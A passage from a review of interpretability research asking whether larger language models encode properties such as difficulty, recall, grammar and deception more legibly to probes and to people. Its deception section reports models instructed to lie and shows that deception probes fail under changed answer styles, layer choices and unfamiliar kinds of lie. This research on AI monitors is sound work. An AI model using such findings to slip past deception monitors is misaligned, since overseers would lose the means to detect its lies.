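The model with 30 million parameters gave the highest scores, at layer 6, while the smallest model often reached only half of the best score. Finke and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the labels from the finished stories. It was right 49 per cent of the time for topic, 22.5 per cent for theme, 14.5 per cent for style and 15.5 per cent for narrative feature. The probes did better than GPT-4o-mini on every model except the smallest. The probes learned from labelled examples, while GPT-4o-mini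 had only the list of possible answers, so this does not show that a tiny model represents style better than GPT-4o-mini does.

In the larger models, probe accuracy was about 30 per cent lower near the first layers than at the best layer. Finke and colleagues conclude that the network learns to detect these properties internally. But most of that accuracy is already available near the input, where activations mainly reflect which words the story contains. A story about a sea voyage uses distinctive words, and the wider activations of a larger model may preserve more information about them.

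### Places and the truth of statements

The best-known comparison of model sizes for facts about the world is Gurnee and Tegmark's from 2023. Garg's spelling baseline has since weakened its result for places in New York City, where the larger Llama-2 model's advantage may have little to do with geography. For places around the world, the probes scored well above the baseline, with an R² of about 0.86 to 0.91. These scores are good evidence that the models represent location, but even the lowest leaves little room for a larger model to improve.

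For truth, the main difference Marks and Tegmark found between model sizes was that the 70-billion-parameter model had a common truth direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which the 13-billion-parameter model lacked. This difference would not show up in probe accuracy on either kind of statement alone, and Garg's text classifier, which used no language model, was nearly perfect on such statements.

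### Whether the model will recall a fact

Probes can also predict whether a model is about to get a fact right. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) studied four Pythia models and two Gemma 2 models, using prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact "known" if most tokens of the correct continuation were among the model's 500 most probable tokens, and "forgotten" if most were in the least probable 30 per cent of the vocabulary. They then used a linear probe to predict the label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced an answer.

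Tamoyan and colleagues measured each probe by its accuracy minus a baseline. They report that this gain grows steadily with the size of the Pythia model, and more on test data than on training data. The second part of this claim depends on the 12-billion-parameter model alone, where the gain was 12.0 percentage points on test data and 11.1 on training data. The gain was slightly smaller on test data at 1.4 billion parameters (2.8 against 3.0) and at 6.9 billion (8.1 against 8.2).

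A falling baseline would explain the steady growth more simply than better representations would. The baseline appears to be the accuracy of always guessing "forgotten", the larger class. Larger models recall more facts, so their classes are more balanced and guessing becomes less accurate. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every model's probe had an AUROC of 0.85, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes and the best cut-off.

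| Pythia model | Test AUROC | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain in points | Gain with AUROC fixed at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 12.0 |

From 1.4 billion parameters upward, nearly the same growth would appear even if the probe did not improve at all. The AUROC, which does not depend on class balance, stays at about 0.85, and the probe's accuracy falls. The probe does improve between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, as its AUROC rises from almost chance to 0.842. This fits Tamoyan and colleagues' conclusion that a model needs some minimum size for the signal to appear, but that the signal does not strengthen in proportion to size after that.

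The Gemma 2 models show the same plateau, with a test AUROC of 0.896 at 2 billion parameters and 0.903 at 9 billion. The gain over the baseline falls from 31.1 to 26.5 points, mainly because the classes are less balanced in the larger model. Gemma 2 2B scores higher than Pythia 12B, so the difference between the two families is larger than any difference within Pythia above 1.4 billion parameters.

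Tamoyan and colleagues also probed Pythia 1.4B at regular intervals during training. Before training began, the probe did no better than the baseline, so a wide network with random weights is not enough for the probe to succeed. Comparing models is still difficult because the labels are specific to each model. A fact can be labeled "forgotten" for one model and "known" for another, or fit neither class and be dropped, so no two models are evaluated on exactly the same labeled facts.

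### How difficult a problem is

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested how well probes can predict the difficulty of a problem in 60 models. The difficulty ratings came from human results for mathematics competition problems (AMC) and programming contest problems (Codeforces), and from the success rates of language models for school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

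For each set, Lugoloobi and Russell took 500 problems, trained linear probes at every layer and at each token position after the problem text, and reported the best result. The score is the Spearman correlation between the probe's ranking of the problems and the true ranking (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The scores were 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K.

To measure the effect of size, they fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect score,

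1 − ρ = C × N^(−α),

where ρ is the correlation, N the number of parameters and C a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. Ten times as many parameters would therefore close about 10 per cent of the remaining distance for AMC, 14 per cent for Codeforces and 5 per cent for GSM8K. A model that scored 0.85 on AMC would be expected to reach about 0.865 at ten times the size. Size explained 40 per cent of the variance in the fit for AMC and 12 per cent for GSM8K.

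These fits pool all the families. Lugoloobi and Russell's scores for individual models show that the trend differs between two of the largest families.

| Model | AMC (human ratings) | Codeforces (human ratings) | GSM8K (model-derived ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
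| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 0.841 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.849 | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

In the Llama models, all three scores rise with each increase in model size. About 70 per cent of the rise for AMC happens between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, the AMC score is the same at 32 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion and improves only at 72 billion. With 500 problems, the sampling error of a correlation near 0.85 is about 0.01, so the small differences below 72 billion are probably noise. In Qwen3, a newer family, the 4-billion-parameter model scores higher on AMC than the 32-billion-parameter model (0.871 against 0.852).

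Further training can change the score as much as size does. On Codeforces, the version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct specialised for programming scores 0.667, which is 0.04 higher than the general version. At 32 billion parameters, the specialised version scores 0.656, which is 0.06 lower than the general one. Between these two sizes, the general version's score rises by 0.09, while the specialised version's falls slightly.

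Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty more clearly than the difficulty that other models experience. Their results suggest this, but the two kinds of rating come from different problems. School problems may differ less in difficulty than competition problems, which would lower the correlation regardless of who rated them. If the model-derived ratings are noisy, as Lugoloobi and Russell suggest, that also lowers the highest score a probe can reach. A fair test would use both kinds of rating on the same problems. The study also lacks a text-only baseline, and a problem's length and vocabulary may predict its difficulty. In Llama, the GSM8K score rises with size about as much as the AMC score does, so the score for model-derived difficulty does not always stay flat.

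They also kept model size fixed and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 64.7 to a peak of 76.2 per cent. During this training, the AMC probe's score held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probe lost up to half of its score in early and middle layers. After they removed the overall trend over training, higher AMC probe scores went with higher benchmark accuracy, and higher GSM8K probe scores with slightly lower accuracy. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that legibility can rise or fall considerably without a change in model size.

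### Deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which have nearly identical architectures. Kumar asked each model 1,000 factual questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. A logistic-regression probe on the last token of the answer then classified which instruction the model had received. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.999 at 1 billion parameters, 0.998 at 4 billion, 0.999 at 12 billion and 1.000 at 27 billion.

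These scores are too close to the maximum to show an effect of size. The probe also mainly detects that the model has been told to deceive, rather than deception itself. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction, and the probe did equally well on these examples and on actual lies (0.998 and 1.000 at 27 billion parameters). A classifier that saw only the text of the answers stayed close to chance at every size, so the probe does not depend on obvious differences in wording. Kumar also ruled out the uncertainty of the model's predictions as the explanation, since removing it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

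Model size appeared to affect probe accuracy once Kumar asked for answers in another style, such as a pirate's, a child's or an academic's. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC was 0.652 at 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485, about chance, at 27 billion. Kumar attributes the decline to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues that a probe learns from neutral text.

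In a follow-up experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The AUROC on these unseen styles averaged 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style, a difference of 0.004 is within sampling error. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the apparent decline with size.

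The results support a different explanation for most of the recovery. In the follow-up experiment, Kumar also tested a probe trained only on neutral text.

| Probe, tested on the same four styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral training text | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Follow-up experiment, neutral training text | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Follow-up experiment, varied training text | 0.979 | 0.983 |

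At 27 billion parameters, the average rose by 0.436 from the first experiment to the follow-up with no change in the style of the training text. Training on varied text added another 0.062. Kumar attributes the discrepancy to the layer probed, which was layer 27 of 62 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the follow-up. The collapse is therefore specific to one layer, and the effect of size disappears even without varied training text.

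The first experiment had no good way to choose between layers, because the best layers of every model score almost perfectly on neutral text and differ only by tiny margins. Kumar's 95 per cent confidence interval for the best layer's relative depth in the 27-billion-parameter model runs from 0.15 to 0.98. A layer chosen for its excellent score on neutral text can be useless on any other text. Varied examples may still have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the layer again during the follow-up training.

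A different dataset can also reverse the trend. In a 2025 study by Gerard Boxo and colleagues, cited by Kumar, deception probes performed near chance on Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached accuracies of 0.8 to 0.9 on those with 7 to 14 billion. Kumar's probe was nearly perfect on an even smaller model. The minimum size for detecting deception therefore depends on the model family and on what the dataset counts as deception.

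Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another, and how well they transfer shows no steady trend with model size. Kumar trained separate probes on instructed lies, on role-play and on answers that contradict a model's estimated beliefs. When tested on the other two kinds, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.53 at 1 billion parameters, 0.55 at 4 billion, 0.58 at 12 billion and 0.42 at 27 billion. Kumar interprets the drop as a sign that larger models separate kinds of deception more sharply. But some of the low scores are far below chance. At 27 billion parameters, the instructed-lies probe scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs because it usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Reversing its output would give 0.853, so the activations still carry information about both kinds of deception.

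Kumar also argues that no single direction represents deception, because a probe limited to the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most regardless of the labels, reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the ordinary probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found similar failures in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained six kinds of probe and tested them on four new kinds of lie, including false claims to be human and denials of dangerous knowledge. Each probe's AUROC, averaged over the four kinds of lie and two layers, was between 0.41 and 0.48. One probe used separate directions for truth and negation, an idea from research on true and false statements, and averaged 0.48. Probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93, but they had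 the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.

The layer mattered here too. A logistic-regression probe's score on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts fell from 0.64 at a relative depth of 0.20 to 0.31 at a depth of 0.66. On claims about being human or an AI, its score rose from 0.76 to 0.84 between the same depths. Results from one model can't show a trend with size, but these do show that 24 billion parameters are not enough to make a deception probe work on new kinds of lie.

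### Where scores rise, level off or fall

Probe scores rise most clearly among small models. For grammaticality, recall and story properties, the smallest model shows little or no signal, and scores rise from there. Recall scores level off by 1.4 billion parameters, and the strongest grammar signals come from models with 3 to 8 billion. Scores for human-rated difficulty keep rising slowly up to about 70 billion parameters, but not in every model family. Scores for inflection and instructed deception stay flat because they are close to perfect even in the smallest models tested. The only large fall is for deception in unfamiliar styles, and it disappears with a different choice of layer.

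| Property | Study | Parameters | Trend with size | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Li and Kim | 14M–14B | Rises, with the strongest signals at 3–8B | Shuffled labels, words before the error, sentence probability, plausibility |
| Inflection | Li and Subramani | 110M–8B | Flat, near the ceiling | Random word labels |
| Story topic, theme, style and narrative feature | Finke and colleagues | 1.25M–35M | Rises from the smallest model | Same training data at every size, comparison with GPT-4o-mini |
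| Location of places in New York City | Gurnee and Tegmark | 7B–70B | Rises, but within reach of spelling alone | Garg's later text-only baseline |
| Truth of number comparisons | Marks and Tegmark | 13B–70B | Common direction only at 70B | Transfer between statement types, Garg's later text-only baseline |
| Whether the model will recall a fact | Tamoyan and colleagues | 70M–12B | Rises up to 1.4B, then flat | Accuracy of always guessing the larger class, untrained 1.4B model |
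| Difficulty rated from human results | Lugoloobi and Russell | 0.5B–72B | Rises slowly, unevenly across families | Held-out problems |
| Difficulty rated from model results | Lugoloobi and Russell | 0.5B–72B | Nearly flat overall, rises in Llama | Held-out problems |
| Instruction to deceive, neutral text | Kumar | 1B–27B | Flat, at the ceiling | Text-only classifier, prediction uncertainty |
| Instruction to deceive, unfamiliar styles | Kumar | 1B–27B | Falls from 4B to 27B in the first experiment, flat in the follow-up | Unseen styles, varied training text |

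## Whether larger models organise properties more cleanly

A probe can score highly even when the model arranges a property messily. If the arrangement is clean, a few neurons or directions should be enough to read the property, and one direction should work across wordings, topics and languages. The distances between activations should also fit the predictions the model makes from them. Researchers have tested each of these signs on different models, and a gain in one does not imply a gain in the others.

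### How many neurons a property needs

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how many neurons a probe needs. They read the inner layer of each MLP, where every entry is the output of one neuron. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of these entries separately, so a single neuron is more likely to have its own meaning than a single entry of the activation. Their k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k neurons. They started with 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained the probe until one neuron was left.

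They tested more than 100 yes-or-no features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included a word's part of speech, the programming language of a file and a person's occupation. The score was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged examples that have the feature and recall is the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags. A model represents a feature sparsely if F1 stays high when k is small.

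On average, larger models represented features more sparsely. Programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, while the sparsity of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features of the written text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may learn features in order of how much each one lowers the loss, in which case even a small model learns parts of speech, but only a larger one has enough neurons to dedicate one to a rarer fact. Larger models may also split features into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words written as if shouted. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, even though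 each responds to something more specific. The measured sparsity therefore depends on whether the researcher's label is as specific as the model's features.

Some of the average trend could come from the larger models also having more neurons to choose from, with 524,288 in the largest and 12,288 in the smallest. If neurons responded to a feature at random, with normally distributed strengths, the best neuron would lie about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean in the largest model and about 3.9 in the smallest. Testing on unseen examples does not remove this advantage, because the chosen neuron really does respond more strongly.

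A neuron with an excellent score for one feature may also respond to others. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the probe's negative examples to lower the score.

Disabling a single neuron also affects a larger model less. When Gurnee and colleagues set one French-detecting neuron to zero in a 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by an average of 8 per cent. Doing the same in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2 per cent, presumably because the larger model has other neurons that do similar work. Finding one neuron that detects French therefore explains less of how the larger model handles French, even if the neuron detects it accurately.

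### One rule or direction for many surface forms

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, tested whether a model can learn a rule from some words and reuse it with others. They trained two early language models, T5 and GPT-2, to translate sentences from one artificial language into another. They then trained each model on a second translation task with the same grammar but entirely different words. Its training examples had at most two levels of nesting, while the test sentences had up to 12, so this training alone did not teach the full grammar. For comparison, they also used a version of the first task that kept the same words but reversed the order of most rules in the target grammar.

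| First task | T5-Base, correct on the second task | GPT2-Medium, correct on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Same grammar, different words | 71.9% | 47.9% |
| Altered grammar, different words | 16.0% | 8.1% |

Only the shared grammar helped, so the models had learned something more general than word combinations. An and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other sizes of T5 and GPT-2 and found that larger models gained more from the first task.

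This is evidence about abstraction, but only indirectly about legibility, because the score comes from the model's answers after further training rather than from reading the grammar in its activations. A larger model may simply need fewer examples to adapt what it has learned.

In the same experiment, T5-Base with random starting weights reached more than 98 per cent accuracy on the first task, but training on that task raised its score on the second by only 2.0 points. A network of the same capacity that lacks broad pre-training can therefore do a task well without learning a reusable rule. The pre-trained T5-Base reached 90 per cent of its eventual performance on the first task about 48,000 training steps before it reached 90 per cent of its eventual transfer performance, so two models with similar accuracy on a task could differ greatly in how abstractly they have learned it.

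Translation provides a more natural test because it keeps the meaning of a passage and changes almost every word. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model, and the researchers compared which features became active on the same passages in different languages. The result is direct evidence that features are less tied to surface form in the larger model. However, it comes from only two models, whose parameter counts Anthropic has not published. Each model also needed its own feature-extracting network, and differences between those networks could account for part of the result.

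For truth, Marks and Tegmark's common direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 70-billion-parameter model also favours the larger model.

Moral concepts give a different result, with directions that partly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes, one for each category in a psychological theory of morality, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The probes' directions would almost coincide if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and would be perpendicular if it stored the categories without any relation between them. In OLMo-2 1B, their average cosine was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the layer. A comparison set of non-moral concepts averaged only 0.013, so this overlap does not arise for every group of concepts.

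Reblitz-Richardson reports that the arrangement remained stable in OLMo-2 7B. Neither model grouped the categories as the psychological theory predicts, although the test had too few possible groupings to give a significant result.

Similar results at two model sizes are weak evidence that size has no effect. Each probe was trained on only 64 examples, and a probe on OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 weights to fit, twice as many as one on the smaller model. Random errors in the estimated directions pull their cosines toward zero, probably more so in the larger model, which could hide a real increase with size.

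### Distances between activations and the model's predictions

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, by Weilun Xu, introduces Subspace PGA, a measure that tests whether the distances between activations reflect the directions that most affect the model's output.

A singular value decomposition of the output matrix sorts the directions of activation space by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The k directions it amplifies most form the readout subspace. For each layer, the method computes the cosine distance between every pair of activations, first using the full activations and then using only the part of each that lies in the readout subspace. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, ρ, measures how well the readout subspace reproduces the arrangement of the full activations.

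Any k-dimensional subspace will preserve some of the distances. The method therefore repeats the calculation with 100 random subspaces of the same size and reports

z = (ρ for the readout subspace − mean ρ for random subspaces) / standard deviation of ρ for random subspaces.

In each of seven Pythia models and three models from other families, the highest z was between 9 and 24. Even the smallest models therefore had a layer that was much better aligned with the readout subspace than chance would predict. The models of width 1,024 or less lost this alignment in their late layers.

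The paper traces the loss to a few dominant directions that move out of the readout subspace during training. For example, an activation might have three entries, the first two of which form the readout subspace, with (1, 0) for prompts that call for "Japan" and (0, 1) for those that call for "Canada". The third entry doesn't affect the output, but it is 10 when the prompt is a question and −10 when the prompt comes from a story.

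| Prompts compared | Cosine in the readout subspace | Cosine of the full activations |
|---|---|---|
| A question and a story, both calling for "Japan" | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| Two questions, one calling for "Japan" and one for "Canada" | 0.00 | 0.99 |

In the full activation, prompts with the same answer are farther apart than prompts with different answers. The information about the answer is still there, and removing the third entry makes it visible again. Removing the dominant directions in the small Pythia models restored the alignment in the same way, which is why the paper describes the structure as masked rather than destroyed.

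The paper attributes the difference between sizes to a trade-off in capacity. A narrow activation presumably has less room to keep the next-token information separate from whatever else the late layers compute. Depth is unlikely to be the cause, since the 410-million-parameter Pythia has 24 layers and loses the alignment, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 and keeps it. But both width and parameter count are much larger in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the width doubles, so comparing the two models doesn't show which of these matters. No Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so the comparison can't be used to locate a threshold either.

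Masking affects some probes more than others. In the toy example, a linear probe with weights (1, −1, 0) ignores the third entry and separates the two answers perfectly. A difference-of-means probe has the same weights if questions and stories are equally common for both answers. But if three quarters of the "Japan" prompts are questions and three quarters of the "Canada" prompts are stories, its weights become (1, −1, 10). It then mostly detects questions and misclassifies every "Japan" story and every "Canada" question. Properties can therefore remain decodable in small models when alignment is lost, but simple probes may become less reliable. This matters for studies such as Li and Kim's that use difference-of-means probes on the last layer.

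A later paper by Xu raises a problem with defining the readout subspace by the strongest directions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, points out that a small change in the scores can have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. If the score for "cup" rises by ε and the score for "glass" falls by ε, then

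change in the scores = ε² + ε² = 2ε²,

change in the prediction ≈ ½ × (½ε² + ½ε²) = ½ε².

The first line adds up the squared changes for all tokens. The second approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the same changes were made to two very unlikely tokens, the change in the scores would still be 2ε², but the change in the prediction would be almost zero.

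Xu sorted the directions of the final activation into 20 equal groups by how much the output matrix amplifies them. He replaced the part of the activation in the least amplified group with its average over other texts and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. In all ten models, the replacement moved the scores less than the random changes did but changed the prediction several times as much on average. The tenth of texts with the largest excess in loss accounted for most of the total excess.

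This is because the weakest directions carry much of the difference between the most likely candidates. They make up 5 per cent of all directions, so they would hold 5 per cent of this difference by chance, but they held several times that share. The strongest directions mainly reflect differences across the whole vocabulary.

Subspace PGA may therefore miss some of the structure that decides between "cup" and "glass". A small model could organise this finer choice better than a large model that scores higher in its late layers. Xu found the effect of the weakest directions in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion, so the effect does not require a large model. However, he measured it only at the final activation, and its importance in the earlier layers that Subspace PGA covers is unknown.

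The output matrix also depends on training choices. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses substantially, changes with settings such as batch size. Models with higher effective rank tend to perform better, but not always. A measure built on the output matrix could therefore differ between two models because their developers trained them differently. This matters less when comparing models within Pythia, which share their training data, than when comparing models from different families.

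Other measures of arrangement show no consistent effect of size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures whether the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree, as they might if a model organises text into a hierarchy. Parameter count alone was a poor predictor of how tree-like the distances were. The 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics was less tree-like than its smaller counterpart on every kind of text, especially programming problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size was also less tree-like than its smaller version on mathematics and programming, the two subjects with the most explicit formal structure.

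Most of the visible differences between sizes were in the first few layers and at the very end, while the middle layers looked similar. A study that examines only the last layer can therefore exaggerate how much size affects the whole network. Properties can also be organised in ways other than a tree, and a probe can detect them without a tree-like arrangement.

### Whether large models converge on one arrangement

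In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when they learn from different data or from different media such as text and images. If this is right, large models may share an arrangement that reflects the structure of the world, and results from one would be more likely to hold for others. Convergence alone would not make properties more legible, since the shared arrangement could still be hard to read.

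The evidence comes from similarity scores. A researcher gives two models the same inputs and compares the distances or correlations within each model's activations. The models' individual directions do not have to match, so the method works even if their widths differ.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that common similarity scores rise with width and depth even without a real relationship between the models. The effect of width is easy to calculate for linear CKA, a widely used score that runs from 0 to 1. If two models of width d produce independent random activations for n inputs, with equal variance in every entry, their expected score is approximately

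d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models of width 512 would score 0.34, and two of width 4,096 would score 0.80. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so width inflates the score less, but a rising score could still come from width alone.

Depth adds to the problem when researchers search for the best-matching pair of layers, as it does when they pick a probe's best layer. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400.

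The proposed correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one text is compared with the other model's activation for a different text. This breaks any real correspondence but leaves the width, depth and variance of the activations unchanged. Repeating the shuffle shows how high the score can get by chance, and only the excess over that level counts as similarity. In the random example above, shuffling would leave the average score at 0.80, so the corrected similarity would be about zero.

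After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared for global scores, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs. Local scores, which measure whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, still showed significant similarity between models of text and images. The paper therefore proposes a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the layout of the whole space. For legibility, this would mean that large models may represent the same two statements as similar without placing true and false statements on opposite sides of a common boundary.

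*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) appears to find the opposite. It correlates the distances between texts in one language model with those in another, both for all texts and for nearby texts only. The correlation was about 0.53 over all texts, but fell to 0.31 within neighbourhoods containing 20 per cent of the texts and to about 0.10 within those containing 0.5 per cent.

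The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Local similarity can be well above chance but still small, and global similarity can be large without rising with model size. The distances between nearby texts are also similar, so small errors can change their order and lower the correlation even if the models broadly agree. The study compares agreement at different neighbourhood sizes, which does not show whether larger models agree more than smaller ones do.

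Different models' representations may also be more similar on a particular task than on text in general. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* examined 50 models from six architecture families on three question-answering benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, it extracted the few directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers. On the same benchmark, the subspaces spanned by these directions had a similarity of up to 0.87 across models, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. The subspace depended more on the benchmark than on the model. Some of this similarity may come from the benchmark's wording and format, since all the models answered the same questions. A test with reworded questions could show whether it does.

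## Whether people understand larger models more easily

Human understandability is how well a person can say what a neuron, feature or circuit does. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out one step of a computation. Understandability can be poor even when a probe works perfectly, because a researcher can measure probe accuracy, sparsity and geometry without understanding how the model works.

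For example, suppose one model has a neuron t that is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a neuron c that is 1 for well-known cities and −1 for obscure ones. A second model has the same information, but its two neurons compute t + c and t − c.

| Statement | First model (t, c) | Second model (t + c, t − c) | Sum of the second model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, well-known city | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
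| True, obscure city | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| False, well-known city | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | −2 |
| False, obscure city | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −2 |

A linear probe separates true from false in both models. In the second, it only has to add the two neurons' activations. But a person who looks at the inputs that most activate the second model's first neuron will find true statements about well-known cities, and can't tell whether the neuron detects truth, fame or both. If thousands of properties are mixed like this, the probe can still work, but someone who examines one neuron at a time will learn very little. Kumar's near-perfect deception probes could have worked even if nobody could explain any neuron in Gemma 3.

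### Olah's curve

In 2019, Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. That year, Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* described a graph that Olah used to show how easy or hard models might be to understand as they get stronger. Hubinger noted that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

Olah's curve of interpretability against model strength starts high, because people can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires and rely on confused substitutes. This dip is the "valley of confused abstractions". As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises until models reach roughly human level. Olah expected it to fall again beyond that point, because the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly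 alien to people.

Olah later played the graph down in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about whether the curve applies to language models. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017, based on his experience with image models, and called it "just a vague idea which may or may not be true". A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand without a hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and the later InceptionV1 seemed clearer still. Olah said these observations were not rigorous or systematic.

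He also raised the possibilities that the weaker models overfitted their training data, that the later ones have less superposition, and that the pattern is specific to vision. He suspected that superposition is the most important factor in language models, because their features are typically active on a much smaller share of inputs than those of vision models.

The same post quotes Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, who doubted that the valley exists in language models. Researchers had found tiny image models very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers were easier to interpret than large ones. That could still fit the curve if one-layer transformers are on its first slope and current models are in the valley. The curve is hard to refute because nobody has specified where a given model belongs on the horizontal axis.

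The vertical axis is ambiguous too. One reply to the post suggested that it could represent how much of a model's ability people understand in total, rather than the share they understand. A person might understand nearly all of a tiny transformer that does very little and only a small part of a large model, but that small part could include more abilities. The experiments below sample individual neurons or features and average how well people, or another model, can interpret them, which measures neither the total nor the share.

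### Human studies of vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the upward part of the curve continues by comparing nine models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), where Olah's observations end.

Researchers chose about 84 units (neurons or output channels) at random from each model. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. They chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and results differed little between models. None of the models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were harder to understand. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million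 didn't raise average accuracy, although it may have made later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units. The new images in this test were those that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, and scores dropped sharply. Participants could often recognise what produced a unit's strongest response without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour.

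The test also has a flaw that affects comparisons between models. A participant can answer correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a control experiment on two of the models, with images from the middle of the activation range in place of the strongly activating examples. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32. In the original study, participants had scored higher on ResNet-50 (83 against 80 per cent). Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 27 points to 23. I therefore put little weight on small differences between models in the 2023 results. The finding that larger models were not much easier to understand is more secure, though the models cover only a 13-fold range of parameter counts.

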